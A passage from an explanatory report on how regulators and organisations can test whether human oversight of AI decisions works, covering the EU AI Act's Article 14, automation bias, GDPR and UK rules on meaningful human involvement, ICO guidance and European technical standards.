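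A planted mistake in a live patient's report could lead to the wrong treatment, whereas a fake weapon added to a bag's X-ray image can't hurt anyone because it exists only on the screen. Suppose a hospital plants 300 errors in live reports and radiologists miss half. If the software that should withdraw the 150 missed errors fails 1% of the time, one or two patients will get a wrong report because of the test. Mixing old scans into the day's queue is safer because nobody is waiting for those results, but the scans still take up radiologists' time, and the software must keep the test reports out of patients' records.

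### Checklists or experiments?

Regulators also have to choose between evidence that is easy to collect and evidence that is convincing. *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (Langer, Lazar and Baum, 2025) compares two ways to check whether an organisation meets its oversight duties.

| | Checklist | Empirical test |
|---|---|---|
| What an auditor looks for | Whether staff have had training and a warning about automation bias, and whether there is a stop button | Whether overseers detect wrong outputs, intervene when needed and override accurately |
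| Advantage | Quick and cheap | Measures whether oversight works |
| Problem | An organisation can tick every box with oversight that doesn't work | Needs time and people who can run experiments, and results may not apply elsewhere |

According to Langer and colleagues, no checklist can be complete, because an auditor can always add another item, such as a maximum length for an overseer's shift. It is also unclear how often an organisation should repeat an experiment, for example whether it should do so after each software update or change of staff. But without testable standards, almost any arrangement could count as compliant, and an organisation could always argue afterwards that it had chosen the best one available.

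A short position paper suggests starting with a checklist and adding an experiment if the result isn't clear enough, but it doesn't test either method. This approach would save money, but it could miss the organisations with the greatest false safety, because a perfect checklist result wouldn't prompt an experiment. It seems better to decide whether to run an experiment based on how much harm an undetected error could do.

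Some oversight duties are hard to test because people disagree about what counts as an error. Laux and Ruschemeier (2025), in *Automation Bias in the AI Act*, discuss a hiring AI whose provider considers it fair if it selects each minority group at no less than 80% of the rate for the most-selected group. The AI invites three of ten women and four of ten men, so the women's rate is 75% of the men's. This fails the provider's rule, but the overseer may reasonably consider the result fair, since one more invitation to a woman would have made the rates equal. EU discrimination law also depends more on context than on a fixed percentage. The organisation can't score the overseer's decision in a test until someone settles which answer is right.

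### Proposals to require evidence

Green proposes what he calls institutional oversight. Before using an algorithm, an agency would have to justify using one at all for the kind of decision involved, and present empirical evidence that the planned human oversight works. The public would then review the justification through a democratic process, and the agency could go ahead only with approval.

The first requirement covers objections that a catch rate can't settle, such as Green's objection to police face recognition.

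*Human oversight done right*, a policy brief written while the AI Act was still a proposal, recommended testing whether human oversight prevents harm in every high-risk use. It also proposed that Article 14 acknowledge that people often can't judge an algorithm's recommendations, and that overseers get feedback on their past decisions. An opinion article in The Parliament Magazine similarly proposed that providers run randomised trials as part of the conformity assessment, which a high-risk system must pass before sale. If a trial found biases that overseers couldn't prevent, nobody could use the system in that form. The article mentions an experiment in which people didn't learn to disregard bad recommendations, even after an explanation and several rounds of practice.

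The final Act doesn't require such trials, and their cost could be a problem, particularly for small companies. The European Commission estimated that 5% to 15% of AI systems on the EU market would be high-risk, according to Laux and Ruschemeier. A provider that sells one system to 200 hospitals could spread the cost by running a single large trial. Each hospital would then need only a smaller test of whether its own staff, with their own workload, get similar results.

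### Does the AI Act require proof?

Under Article 14, providers must design high-risk AI so that people can oversee it "effectively", but the article sets no minimum rate at which overseers must catch errors and doesn't mention testing them. To address automation bias, providers only have to enable overseers "to remain aware" of it.

Laux and Ruschemeier believe this is the first EU rule to name a cognitive bias. They see a considerable risk that providers will treat it as a duty to notify, which a paragraph in the manual could satisfy. Awareness of the bias may also do little to reduce it. In one of the warning experiments described earlier, participants estimated the AI's error rate almost correctly but still followed many of its mistakes.

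The duty to raise awareness of automation bias also falls only on the provider, although the deployer controls many causes of this bias, such as workload and working conditions. Laux and Ruschemeier argue that deployers should share this duty, because they already have to give overseers the necessary training and support.

They also argue, based on the word "effectively", that a provider hasn't met the requirement for effective oversight if it never checks whether its measures against automation bias work. On this reading, the Act does require some evidence. That is plausible, but the duties don't apply yet, so a regulator or court may not decide the question for years.

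Proving a violation would be difficult. One wrong decision rarely shows automation bias, because an unbiased reviewer might have made the same mistake. Recreating the oversight process as an experiment would usually be too slow and expensive for a lawsuit. Laux and Ruschemeier expect courts to rely on expert witnesses, who could examine the instructions overseers received or time stamps that suggest inattention. They call empirical testing a potential "gold standard" but doubt that lawmakers will require it for all high-risk AI.

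The Act warns about relying too much on AI but doesn't mention relying on it too little. Laux and Ruschemeier point out that this may encourage providers to design systems that people override too often. A test that measures only the share of AI errors people catch would also reward overriding too often.

Article 14 may not cover some systems at all. A provider can decide for itself that a system isn't high-risk if, for example, the system isn't meant to replace or influence a completed human assessment without proper human review. Laux and Ruschemeier object that people may rely on such a system too much anyway, and that no authority has to check the provider's decision before the system goes on sale.

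### When is human involvement "meaningful"?

Data protection law is concerned instead with whether a person really made the decision. Article 22 of the GDPR restricts solely automated decisions, and *Explaining automated decision-making* (Rijo, 2026) links an €825 million fine for Uber to this provision.

In 2023, the EU's Court of Justice ruled on SCHUFA, a German credit agency whose scores lenders use to decide on loans. It held that producing a score can itself be an automated decision under Article 22 of the GDPR if the lender draws strongly on it. Laux and Ruschemeier conclude that an organisation could fulfil its oversight duties under the AI Act and still be making automated decisions under the GDPR, because a person with full authority to decide may in practice just follow the score.

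An organisation could test whether loan officers rubber-stamp an AI's scores by giving them the same fictitious applications with different scores. If their decisions nearly always change with the score, they are relying heavily on it. But this test measures how much the score influences decisions, not whether the decisions are accurate. Officers who overrode scores at random would look more independent than officers who followed accurate ones.

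Since 5 February 2026, the UK's version of the GDPR has defined a decision as solely automated if there is "no meaningful human involvement" in taking it. *Automated individual decision-making* (2018), the part of UK data protection law that covers law enforcement, now has the same wording.

*The Machine Recommends, the Official Signs* (Huq, 2026) explains that a person affected by a significant, solely automated decision has the right to be informed about it, make representations, obtain human intervention and contest it. These safeguards don't apply if human involvement was meaningful, even if AI strongly influenced the result. As in the EU, this gives organisations a reason to exaggerate their reviewers' role.

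The ICO's *What does the UK GDPR say about ADM?* (2026), draft guidance on automated decision-making, lists what the human should do or have:

- review the decision at a point when they can still affect the outcome;
- be able to influence the outcome;
- have the discretion and authority to change it;
- have the training and qualifications to understand the system's logic, outputs, limitations and risks;
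- take into account the data and factors behind the decision.

Organisations should apply these criteria to every decision and keep a record of how the human was involved. Spot checks are not enough, because they leave some decisions unchecked.

This may conflict with reducing errors. In the previous section's example, careful checks of the 2,000 least certain outputs left far fewer errors than hurried checks of all 10,000. If the outputs were significant decisions about people, the 8,000 unchecked ones would count as solely automated under the ICO's draft. The organisation could usually still check only the 2,000, but it would have to offer the four safeguards for the other 8,000 and meet stricter conditions if those decisions relied on sensitive data such as health records.

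The ICO found that most of the employers it examined thought their recruitment tools only supported human decisions, but the evidence it saw indicated that the tools were making decisions by themselves. Employers couldn't consistently show how they stopped busy managers from relying too heavily on the scores. Years earlier, according to Data Protection Report's *ICO blog post on AI and solely automated decision-making* (2019), the ICO had warned that decisions might count as solely automated if reviewers routinely agreed with an AI and couldn't show that they had genuinely assessed its outputs.

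None of the ICO's five criteria measures accuracy. The guidance is also still a consultation draft that will inform a statutory code of practice, according to the ICO's *Automated decision-making, including profiling* (2026). The ICO's *AdTech 3.0* (2026) still described the regulator's guidance on AI and automated decisions as forthcoming in November.

### Could UK law require more?

Huq argues that British public bodies already have a duty to find out whether their AI is reliable. In a 1970s case, the education secretary ordered Tameside council to go ahead with a plan for comprehensive schools because he doubted that the council could select pupils for its grammar schools in time. Teachers had threatened not to help, but he hadn't found out whether the council could manage without them, and Lord Diplock concluded that he had not adequately informed himself. Huq thinks an official who relies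 heavily on an AI's recommendation should similarly have to find out how well the AI was tested and whether it suits the decision.

This duty would be weaker than a requirement to prove that oversight works. Courts intervene only if no reasonable authority could have been satisfied with the inquiries made. Even an official who knew the AI's error rate might not know how many of its errors staff catch.

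In September 2026, Parliament's Joint Committee on Human Rights concluded that having a human in the loop isn't enough to make human involvement meaningful. According to *Human rights in the loop* (Crick, 2026), the committee's view is that reviewers need enough information and independence to form an objective opinion, rather than one simply shaped by the system. Crick, a government scientific adviser writing in a personal capacity, adds that reviewers also need permission and time to act on that opinion.

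The Joint Committee on Human Rights' *Human Rights and the Regulation of AI* (2026) calls for a dedicated AI law and a new regulator. It also criticises large technology companies' freedom to pass liability on to the organisations that use their systems. The government had two months to respond to these recommendations. According to Privacy International's *PI seeks to inform inquiry of UK Joint Committee on Human Rights*, the deadline passed without any commitments.

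### European technical standards

How much evidence providers need under the AI Act may depend on technical standards. European standards bodies write these detailed specifications at the Commission's request. Once the EU has formally published a reference to a standard, the law presumes that a provider who follows it meets the requirements that the standard covers.

In early 2025, Langer and colleagues described two relevant documents as still in development: a "Trustworthiness Framework" from the European bodies CEN and CENELEC, and the international draft ISO/IEC CD 42105. The EU postponed the duties for high-risk AI in July 2026, partly because standards weren't ready.

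If the final standards require only training and a stop button, a provider could comply without learning how many errors overseers catch. Laux and Ruschemeier want the standards to refer to the current state of research on automation bias, so providers would have to update their measures as the evidence changes. They suggest a checklist verified by psychologists could be a cheaper alternative to testing every system.
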